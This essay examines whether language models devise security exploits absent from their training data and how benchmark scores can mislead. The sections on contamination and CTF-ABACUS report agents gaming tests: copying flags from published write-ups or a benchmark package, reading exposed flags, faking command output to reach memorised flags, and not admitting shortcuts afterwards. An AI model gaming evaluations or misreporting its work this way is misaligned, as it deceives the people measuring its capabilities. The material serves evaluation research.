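# Can language models produce workarounds absent from their training data, and how would we tell?

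## What would count as a workaround absent from the training data?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large collection of text and code, to produce text and code. Software companies and security researchers now use these models to look for flaws in software and to build working demonstrations that the flaws matter. Some of their findings appear in no earlier report. Some people say the models have begun to devise ways around technical defences that nobody had documented, while others say they recombine, quickly and in great quantity, what people documented long ago. Part of that dispute is about facts, but a good deal of it is about what "new" means. A workaround, meaning a way of defeating a system, can be new in one respect and decades old in another, or new to the model but already known to others.

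### Flaws and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's makers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working demonstration that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a program. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it when someone finds it. Once someone has disclosed or patched it, it is a known vulnerability, or N-day. A flaw can be a zero-day even if a criminal group or an intelligence agency has secretly known about it for years, because the definition considers only whether the maintainers knew.

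Security researchers distinguish types of flaw from individual flaws and number the two separately. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists types of flaw, or vulnerability classes, in the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A vulnerability in a particular product gets a CVE identifier once it is public, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. A technique is a reusable way of turning a type of flaw into an effect; the nearest term in MITRE's *CWE Glossary* is "attack pattern". An exploit chain joins several vulnerabilities or techniques so that each makes the next possible. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that people often assemble both simple and complex exploits from modular parts, many of which carry over to similar flaws in the same program.

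### What a model learns from

Training data now come from many kinds of sources. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone (a token is a word or a piece of one), including source code and technical documentation. Some of the text came from web pages collected between about March 2013 and May 2026 by OpenAI's own crawler and by Common Crawl, a public web archive. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from third parties, worked with professionals who wrote material for it, and generated synthetic data with its earlier models. It also used data from people's use of products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings.

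*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, notes that reinforcement learning has shifted attention away from web text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. If a model finds a trick this way, the trick is part of its training even though no person wrote it down. Synthetic data can also contain tricks that no person wrote down. So "absent from the training data" and "undocumented by people" don't imply each other.

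A training cutoff is the date after which material is supposed to be missing from the training data. Developers usually state a single date, but the actual boundary is less clear. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point at which their answers abruptly got worse. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, that point was September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model itself gave September 2021 when asked. *Dated Data* (2024) traces some of the mismatch between stated dates and what models know to old text in newer web-archive crawls and to trouble with removing duplicates.

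Pęzik and colleagues estimate the *earliest* date at which a model's knowledge plausibly ends, which is the right estimate if the worry is outdated advice. A claim of novelty requires the date of the latest document that could have been in the training data, because a single page may be enough to supply the workaround.

Recall is producing an answer or technique that appeared in the model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in what a model learned from or can look up. Provenance is where an answer came from, which may be the target, an outside source, memory, or the model's own working. A correct answer about a recent event need not come from training. For example, the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 (the standing instructions that its developer, Anthropic, puts before a conversation) contains a notice about events of June 2026, which postdate the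 model's training data (Willison, 2026).

### Four things that can be new

Suppose a program written last week copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that the data fit. MITRE's *CWE-120* lists this mistake as the "classic buffer overflow". MITRE notes that researchers used that name between roughly 1995 and 2005 to distinguish copies without length checks from other kinds of flaw then emerging. People had already known about the unchecked copies for decades. GCVE's *CWE-120*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 5,694 recorded vulnerabilities that refer to this type.

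Now a language model reads last week's program and reports the missing check. Nobody had reported this flaw, and the maintainers did not know about it. If the model's training ended last year, its training data cannot have contained the flaw, because the program did not exist yet. But this kind of mistake is among the most familiar in computing, so it is correct to say both that the model found something absent from its training data and that it applied a lesson it had met thousands of times.

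They are talking about different things. At least four can be new:

- A single flaw: one mistake, at one place, in one program. Every new program is a potential supply of these.
- A chain. Every part may be documented although nobody has joined the parts in this order to reach this result. Even then the joining may be old. MITRE keeps a category of "named chains" for sequences of weaknesses so common that they have CWE numbers of their own.
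- A technique, which other people could reuse on other targets. It can apply to a type of flaw that has sat in the catalogue for years, and it may make dangerous what everyone had considered harmless.
- A class of flaw, meaning a kind of mistake that nobody had recognised as one. People seldom find these.

These do not necessarily increase together. A textbook technique may be enough to exploit a new flaw, and a new technique may first be used on a flaw that the maintainers patched years ago. A headline such as "AI discovers unknown vulnerability" establishes only the first of the four items in the list.

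Even a "class" has no fixed size. MITRE arranges its types in a hierarchy, from "pillars", the most abstract, down to "variants" tied to a particular language or technology. The unchecked copy is in the middle, beneath a broader type that covers any improper operation at the bounds of a memory buffer. A flaw that matches no listed variant will probably still match a more abstract type. Whether it is a new kind of flaw then depends on which level one uses, and two competent people could answer differently even if they agree about the code.

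A claim that a workaround is "absent from the training data" must specify what is absent. A single flaw that isn't in the data is easy to create, since anyone can write a new program with a mistake in it. At the other extreme, no model or person could produce a workaround without having encountered even the programming language or the idea of a security flaw. The claims worth arguing about lie between these extremes, and most of them concern chains and techniques.

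### New to the model, new to the world

Whether a workaround is new also depends on whom it is new to, and work on human creativity offers a useful distinction. *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), a survey by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if it is P-creative and no one else in history has had it before.

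In *Creativity in a nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks we should call the remark truly imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. But she thinks the girl deserves less credit if an adult had introduced some of the key ideas while talking with her around the topic.

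Two awkward cases arise when a model takes the girl's place. In the first, a researcher has published a technique somewhere the crawlers never reached, or after they stopped, and the model works out the same technique from the target in front of it. A specialist who knows the publication will point to prior art, meaning earlier public work that already contains the result. The specialist is correct that the technique was already public, but this is badly misleading about what the model can do, because the model found the technique without having seen the publication.

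In the opposite case, the model repeats a trick from its training data that someone once described in an obscure forum post or a comment in abandoned code. A panel of specialists has never seen the trick and judges it original. This is recall, so it isn't novel in either of Boden's senses, since an idea has to be new to its author before it can be new to history. Expert review alone cannot catch this error, because no panel has read as much text as the model was trained on.

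Boden's reservation about the helpful adult also applies to language models. The prompt may contain hints from a person or from the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks results.

Whether a technique is "new to the world" depends on context. Wiggins (2006), commenting on Boden, points out that the choice is not binary, since an act can be historically creative in one society and merely psychologically creative in another. Security has many such societies, and some do not publish, so a literature search can support at most the claim that a technique is new to the public record.

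The kind of novelty that matters depends on what someone wants to know. Boden leaves historical novelty to historians of art, science and technology, and treats psychological novelty as what a psychologist has to explain. Defenders' interest is closer to the historians', because they need to know whether anyone has already built a protection against the technique. People who want to predict how a model will do on its next target care more about psychological novelty. For them, independently reinventing a published technique is strong evidence of a model's ability, while reciting an unknown one is weak evidence.

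### Recombination or invention

Boden also sorts creativity by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what is possible within a conceptual space, Boden's term for an accepted style of thinking with its own mostly unstated rules. Transformational creativity means altering or dropping one of those rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up the assumption that every organic molecule is an open string of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

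People who ask whether models recombine or invent are contrasting combination with transformation. Combination can also produce something new to the world (the historical sense of "new"), though people who ask the question often assume that only transformation can. In one of Boden's examples, Shakespeare's image of sleep combines two dull ideas and was, as far as anyone knows, historically new. The contrast also leaves out exploration, although Boden thinks that the vast majority of historically creative work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. Crick and Watson, for example, spent most of their time exploring.

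Much security research looks exploratory in this sense, because researchers take a system's actual rules and find out what they permit. How much is left to find depends on the space. Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), compares noughts and crosses, where people have already made every possible move, with chess, where the number of possible moves is finite but astronomically large. Software is surely more like chess, so a model could keep producing undocumented exploits for a long time without ever transforming the space.

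Another reason to take recombination seriously is that Boden, in 2009, thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Programs could easily put ideas side by side, but they lacked the rich store of knowledge needed to generate and prune combinations so that many were worth having. In an earlier paper, *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden likewise expected that AI would find it easier to produce new ideas than to evaluate them. Training on trillions of tokens now gives language models much of the knowledge that earlier programs lacked. Exploits are also easier to evaluate automatically than poetry, because an exploit either has its effect or does not, and a program can often check which.

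The boundary between exploring and transforming is soft. Boden says there is "no clear-cut distinction", since any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. In a comment beneath the National Humanities Center essay, the AI researcher Alan Bundy argues that above each conceptual space there is another, made of rules for changing rules, so that transforming the lower space is just exploring the upper one. He gives the example of rugby, where players explore the rules while the board that revises the rules explores a space of its own. Wiggins raised the same objection, and Boden replied that transformation changes some of the initial rules while exploration changes none. Her reply preserves the distinction but leaves open which of a field's habits count as its rules.

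Suppose a model adapts a published technique until it works against a defence that the technique's author never faced. One reader might call this a tweak, another might say the model removed a limit the field had treated as fixed, and both could be right. Boden advises asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative. For a workaround, that means asking separately how far the flaw, the chain, the technique and the class are from their nearest documented examples.

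### Why absence is hard to prove

That measurement requires a record of the training data, which outsiders do not have. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the crawled sites only by kind, such as technical repositories and community sites. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported on 7 August 2026, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so outsiders cannot tell which archive to search.

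Developers publish these summaries only because the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content of general-purpose models, a rule enforced since 2 August 2026. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since recorded 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. It grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while those for models from Pleias, a much smaller developer, get A or A+ on both.

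California asks for less, only a "high-level summary" (Public.law, *Civil Code section 3111*). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long, mentions "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little, and that the developer xAI is appealing a ruling that upheld the California law, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets. Lawmakers wrote these rules with copyright holders and privacy in mind, and even a fully compliant summary would not show whether the data contain one particular technique.

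Full access to the training data would help, but only partly. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than fifty thousand years to read 10 trillion tokens. Computers can search that much text for an exact phrase, but the same technique may appear in other words, in another programming language, in the transcript of a talk, or as code with no explanation. If its parts are spread across a dozen documents, someone has to decide whether the data "contain" it. Some of the material was also never public. If a researcher used a coding product to work on an unpublished flaw and did not opt out of training, traces of that work could in principle reach a later model, and no search for prior art would reveal them.

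Finding the technique in the training data would refute the claim that it was absent, but would not prove that the model recalled it, since the model may have derived it independently. Failing to find the technique supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough.

The available evidence is indirect. Evaluators test models on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises solved by recovering a secret string, and in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. They can also restrict a test to flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. Maintainers can confirm that a vulnerability in real software was genuine and that they had not known of it. Specialists can search for prior art and report where they looked. Researchers can use logs of a model's work to separate what it took from the target from what it looked up or got from a person, but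 the logs don't show what it recalled from training. For the few models with open training data, researchers can search the data for the output itself. Mathematics and cryptography offer a comparison from outside security, because a computer or a simple calculation can often confirm that a result is correct, so that only its novelty is in dispute.

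## How can a model pass a security test without discovering anything?

In a capture-the-flag task, the grader only checks whether the string submitted by the agent (a model in a harness that lets it take many actions in a row) matches the flag. The agent can therefore pass without exploiting the target. It may have seen the flag in training, found a contestant's solution on the web, opened a file where someone had left the flag, or guessed. In other test formats, file names, labels or a project's version history can reveal which code is flawed or how the maintainers repaired it.

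An agent that takes one of these routes has not worked anything out from the target, so its success is not evidence of novelty, even in Boden's weaker sense of an idea new to whoever has it. Interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing how often agents take each route.

### Solutions that someone has already published

After a security competition, contestants and organisers often post write-ups explaining how to solve the tasks. If researchers build a benchmark from old competitions, these write-ups can end up in a model's training data, and agents can find them during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for both problems. They ran two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each with three models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents attempted 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses competition tasks from 2017 to 2023, and then the tasks from five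 live competitions in July and August 2025. They had three attempts at each task, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused tasks and 6.3% of the live ones.

The models may well have seen the old tasks, since their developers give training cutoffs of April 2024 or later, after the last of the benchmark's competitions, and many of the tasks had public write-ups. But the live tasks may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, weights each event by participation, placements and community votes, and the live events had an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the old ones. These weights are a coarse measure because they describe whole events, not individual tasks. The counts are also small. The published percentages fit a pool of 176 live tasks, of which the best pairing of model and harness solved 17 and three of the six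 pairings solved nine each. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because all six pairings did at least twice as well on the old benchmark. But the comparison can't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of memory by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt to use no pre-trained knowledge of the assignment and rely only on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of tasks solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They infer that contamination probably explains a significant part of the original success.

 

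The test doesn't support an inference this strong. A model cannot reliably set aside what it has learned, and the instruction may have reduced its use of ordinary security knowledge. Chance could also explain the fall of fourteen tasks, since it would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten if the runs were independent.

The web-search experiment is easier to interpret, because the logs show what the agent fetched. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool, and its success rate on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07% (from 68 solves to 130 across the three models). They counted 71 cases in the logs where the agent turned to an existing solution, copying a flag in 63 and using a write-up in eight. Those cases could account for the whole gain of 62 solves, although the agent might have solved some of the tasks anyway. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package,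 which contains every flag, and read the one it needed.

This does not show how often agents search for answers unprompted, because the new prompts told the agent to begin with a web search, and the sample plan in at least one of them mentioned researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that human contestants search too. Searching need not invalidate a result. In one run they describe in detail, the agent read general tutorials and then solved the task on the target itself.

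Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found much less of this when they reviewed the centre's old evaluation logs in 2025. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 competition tasks, 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from searching for flags or walkthroughs. They call this a lower bound because the AI tool that searched the logs can miss cases. According to CAISI, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way, and both were among the more capable models in the sample. Every model tried guessing on at least one task, but no guess was right.

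Models try shortcuts far more often than they succeed with them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried a shortcut on flag tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before they publish capability results, and to their knowledge no shortcut has inflated a published score. They also found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done when asked afterwards, so asking them cannot replace reading the transcripts.

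A model can appear to work out an answer that it is recalling from memory. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), describes a behaviour called soliloquizing, which EnIGMA's developers had reported. In a single response, the model writes its thoughts, its commands and made-up output for those commands, then arrives at a memorised flag without having interacted with the target.

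### Answers left inside the test

An agent without internet access can still find the answer if it was left in the test environment. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one Cybench task accidentally contained the flag, and that agents had found it.

Tests of flaw detection leak their answers more crudely. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) points out that files in the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of more than 80,000 artificial code examples, are named after the type of flaw they contain. The function names also typically include "good" or "bad". *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that its developers removed these clues before using the code, by deleting comments and replacing the telltale names with random ones.

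Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on such names in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*. They renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-5 fell from 0.87 to 0.84 and GPT-4o from 0.74 to 0.69, while o3-mini stayed at 0.86. The names helped some models a little, but most of the score did not depend on them. Renaming leaves the structure of a public test case intact, so the models could still have learned the benchmark itself. Some of the scores were also less impressive than they look. GPT-4o flagged practically every flawed case, but only 59% of its warnings were correct, about what one would expect from a model that flagged nearly everything.

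A model can pass a security test by comparing the target with a clean copy. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), models found 75 to 83% of the flaws planted in hardware designs for a contest, but they had access to the original designs. One of the four detectors compared the two versions directly. The other three retrieved the original as context and did almost as well, so they too may have found the flaws by comparison rather than analysis. An engineer checking a real design has no clean original to compare it with.

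Version history, the record of a project's successive states kept in a system such as Git, is the leak that researchers have measured best, although the measurements come from ordinary programming and not from security. If an agent has to repair an old version of a project and its workspace includes the later history, it already has access to the official repair. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on SWE-Bench-Pro, a programming benchmark, with and without the later history. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that a similar clean-up of another benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0, and raised none of the eight models' scores. The size of the effect depends on which material a model habitually inspects, so a leak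 can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe the same problem in tests of vulnerability repair. In one run, the agent fetched the maintainers' fix from the web. In another, the bug description mentioned an earlier issue, and the agent looked it up in the project's history and found the same fix there. In a third, it read the evaluator's files and produced an edit identical to the official fix. They remark that a human developer would have searched the history in the same way.

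Whether such a search invalidates the result therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes between whether a test exposes a shortcut, whether the agent uses it, and whether that makes the score misleading. If an agent deliberately opens an exposed file that turns out to be irrelevant, its score is still valid.

A pass can also mislead even when no answer has leaked. Le and colleagues first checked whether an input known to crash the original program still crashed the repaired one, then ran tests that the maintainers had written for their own fix. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the first check in 90.2% of 112 cases and the second in 60.7%, so many of its patches stopped the crash without doing what the maintainers wanted. Hamin and Edelman found a related problem in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which requires an exploit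 for a particular known vulnerability. In 4.8% of the logs, the agent achieved the required effect by crashing the server with a generic attack, without using the vulnerability. That is sixteen times the rate they found for looked-up answers on Cybench.

Designers can close most of these channels. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) built *VEX-BENCH*, a set of 75 cases in which an agent must determine whether a known vulnerability in a component affects the software that uses it. They removed the version history, kept the labels out of the agent's environment, and had security experts write answers that appear nowhere online. To check for memorization, they asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the text of 19 public code proposals behind the cases. Only one of the 38 completions contained a match, and those ten tokens repeated a title in the prompt. This check detects word-for-word memory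 but would miss a remembered idea.

### From a flag to the run that produced it

Most existing benchmarks lack such protections, and people still quote their scores. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of those scores reflects real exploitation. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, uses the trace, a record of the agent's actions and the output it received.

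The agents ran in D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and executors that carry out its instructions. CTF-ABACUS first merges the planner's and executors' records into one sequence in time order, *T* = (*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). Each step *e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) pairs an action with an observation, such as a command with its output. CTF-ABACUS drops steps that only pass messages within the harness. It doesn't count the model's written reasoning as a step, but keeps it because a flag may first appear there.

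Each step then gets two labels. One is a phase from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which runs from preparation through intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation to post-exploitation. The other is a technique from a public catalogue suited to the type of task, such as MITRE's CWE. If an action fits no entry, the system proposes a new technique for a person to check.

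Next, the system looks for the events that decide the verdict. It can read the flag's first appearance, *f*, and the first submission directly from the trace. The exploitation act, ξ, is the first step that genuinely exploits the target, and it must belong to the vulnerability-analysis phase or a later one. ξ is harder to identify because the system has no reference solution, so a model has to infer it from what the trace shows.

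Provenance then follows mostly from the order of events:

- If the flag came from the target after ξ, the run is a genuine solve.
- If it came from the target and the trace contains no ξ, the run is an "undemonstrated exploit", which usually means that the flag was lying exposed.
- If it came from an outside source, the agent looked it up.
- If it appears only in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model derived it, recalled it, guessed it or picked it up from the context of the run, or whether the evidence is too thin to say.

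Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every run independently, so that neither could favour a solver from its own family unnoticed. A blind audit of how well the labels fitted the traces gave an average score of 98.3 out of 100. Security researchers also rejudged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of genuine solves and 86.7% of the verdicts of undemonstrated exploits. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial tasks even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

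### How many flags had an exploit behind them

They applied the system to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks (Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench). Three models came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max). These agents are much stronger than those in CTFusion. They recovered 1,056 flags. The published counts and percentages imply the following breakdown.

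| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no demonstrated exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked from the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Depending on the benchmark, 62 to 87% of flags had a demonstrated exploit behind them. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for those flags, every model's score fell, by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. The drop varied more between benchmarks, from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. The correlation between the old and new model rankings (1 means an identical order) was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on Hack The Box, where the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

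Milner and colleagues found that 31% of the flags agents recovered on Cybench, including exposed flags, had neither a demonstrated exploit nor a checked derivation behind them. CAISI's figure of 0.3% for the same benchmark isn't directly comparable, because CAISI measured successful lookups as a share of all logs.

They also tested a simpler method, a detector that found the command that produced the flag and classified it by keywords. Its F1 was 0.28, and it marked as suspect 28.2% of the flags with an exploit behind them and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, which is hardly better than ignoring the command. Summaries of whole runs, such as the mix of tools an agent used, did only slightly better. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a way of reading an exposed flag in another, so telling them apart requires knowing what the agent had already established when it issued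 the command.

### The flags that first appeared in reasoning

In 127 runs, a flag appeared in the model's reasoning before any tool had returned it. People examined every run and concluded that the model had derived the flag in 115 of them, meaning that it computed the flag in its reasoning without an observation to confirm it. They concluded that the model had recalled the flag from memory in only nine runs, taken it from the context of the run in one, and guessed it by luck in another. One case remained unclear. On one task, all six models derived the flag and none carried out the intended attack.

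The strict scoring rule gives no credit for these 115 flags, which seems harsh as a test of whether the model did the work. If they were credited, scores would fall by about 12 points on average instead of about 21.

Among the flags that remain unsupported, the agents found 151 exposed in the test environment and recalled or looked up 17. Unsupported success on these benchmarks therefore comes mostly from unprotected flags rather than memorisation. Designers who want more trustworthy scores would probably gain more from checking what the environment exposes than from keeping the tasks away from crawlers.

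In one of the few clear cases of recall or lookup, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not reach the host to download a program it needed, described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and found the organisers' write-up in a public repository. Neither agent could access what it was supposed to analyse, so some of these cases may reflect broken test environments as much as the models' behaviour.

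However, the count of nine includes only recalled *flags*, and the number of recalled solutions could be much larger. If a model remembers a write-up and carries out its steps against the target, the exploit precedes the flag, and CTF-ABACUS correctly records a genuine solve because the agent did the work. A derivation can also follow a remembered method. The low count therefore does not refute Lee and colleagues' suspicion that contamination helped their agents on old tasks.

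A trace can show that an agent carried out an exploit, but not whether the technique was new, because the technique labels in CTF-ABACUS are too broad. The most common label in the exploitation phase, covering 40% of its steps, is writing a script to solve the task, which can describe either a textbook attack or an unpublished one. An action that matches no listed technique is the closest CTF-ABACUS comes to a sign of novelty. But people add a technique to the list only after aligning it with an existing standard, so a new entry shows that the list was incomplete, not that the agent invented something.

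## Does testing on material newer than the training data rule out recall?

A trace can't show whether an agent remembered its method, but dates can narrow the possibilities. If nobody knew of a flaw when a model's training ended, the model cannot have memorised it. Anthropic relied on this argument when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that the model had nearly exhausted the existing benchmarks, and that tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to distinguish a new ability from a remembered solution. When they asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore had it look for previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, reasoning that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

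### From "unknown" to "genuine"

The argument is that nobody knew of the flaw, so the training data contain no description of it, and the model must therefore have found it by analysing the target.

Testers can't fully verify that a flaw was previously unknown, because a duplicate looks like a new discovery until someone checks the maintainers' records. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that three real flaws in browser engines came to light while they were building and running their benchmark. Two were zero-days in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome, but the third, in Mozilla's SpiderMonkey, had already been reported.

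The inference from "nobody knew" to "not in the training data" is sounder. The conclusion can hold even if someone did know about the flaw, because a secret that never reached a web page or a code repository can't be in the data. But the data can contain a lot of information relevant to a flaw without containing a report of it. Many of the bugs that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, in open-source programs whose code was very probably in its training data, along with fixes for similar mistakes nearby.

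In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran a similar test but make a more careful claim. They tried 24 pairings of model and harness on an open-source production system whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time, and confirmed 265 distinct security problems. They argue that using unpublished vulnerabilities reduces the risk that a model is recalling published vulnerability labels, but does not rule out earlier exposure to the source code or to related defects.

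If the first two steps hold, the discovery is genuine in the sense that the model did not recall this particular flaw, though it may still have recalled everything else it needed.

### How large a gap would a small sample miss?

Researchers use the training cutoff in two ways. First, they test a model on flaws newer than the cutoff. If the date is right, one success is enough to show that the model can do the task without having the answer in memory. Second, they compare success rates on tasks from before and after the cutoff to estimate how much memory inflates the model's scores on older tasks. This is harder and requires many tasks.

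In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on only 30 vulnerabilities, 15 chosen at random from before the models' training cutoffs and 15 from after. The cutoffs were September 2023 for GPT-4o and August 2023 for Claude 3 Haiku. They chose these models because earlier cutoffs left more new vulnerabilities to draw on. The agents had to repair each vulnerability and, as a separate task, write a proof of concept (an input that triggers it).

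GPT-4o repaired five of the older flaws and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired three older and two newer flaws. GPT-4o produced the only proof of concept, for an older flaw. A statistical test gave *p* = 0.27, so differences this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the cutoff made no difference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues conclude that results for the older and newer flaws do not differ significantly.

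That is correct, but it rules out very little. Suppose an agent solves 3 of the 15 newer tasks. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, it would have to solve at least 10 of the 15 older tasks for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it solved 9, the gap would be 40 percentage points and still not significant.

If memory doubled an agent's true success rate, from 20% on new tasks to 40% on old ones, the same test would detect the difference in about 11% of experiments with 15 tasks of each kind. It would miss even a tripling, to 60%, more than half the time. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, researchers would need eighty or ninety tasks of each kind. The proof-of-concept results are even less informative, because a success rate near zero can hardly fall any further.

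*CyberGym* (2025) offers a much larger comparison. The benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of which an automated testing service called OSS-Fuzz had found. In the main task, the agent receives a short description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Four models had more than 50 tasks that postdated their cutoffs:

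| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | *p* (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did marginally better on the newer flaws, which is decent evidence against a large effect of memory on all of them. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two fifths, but it had only eight successes in the newer group, so the data are compatible with no effect of memory and also with more than half of its successes on the older flaws coming from memory. Reassuringly, in a harder version of the test that omitted the description, GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws overall and the same share, 5 of 142, of the newer ones.

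*CyberGym* also treats the models' low success rates as a sign that they were not retrieving answers. That argument no longer holds because success rates have risen. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks, whereas *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, an August 2026 survey, lists 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The before-and-after comparison also can't be repeated with the newest models. The latest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's web data for GPT-6 Astra run to May 2026, so none of the flaws are newer than that model's training data.

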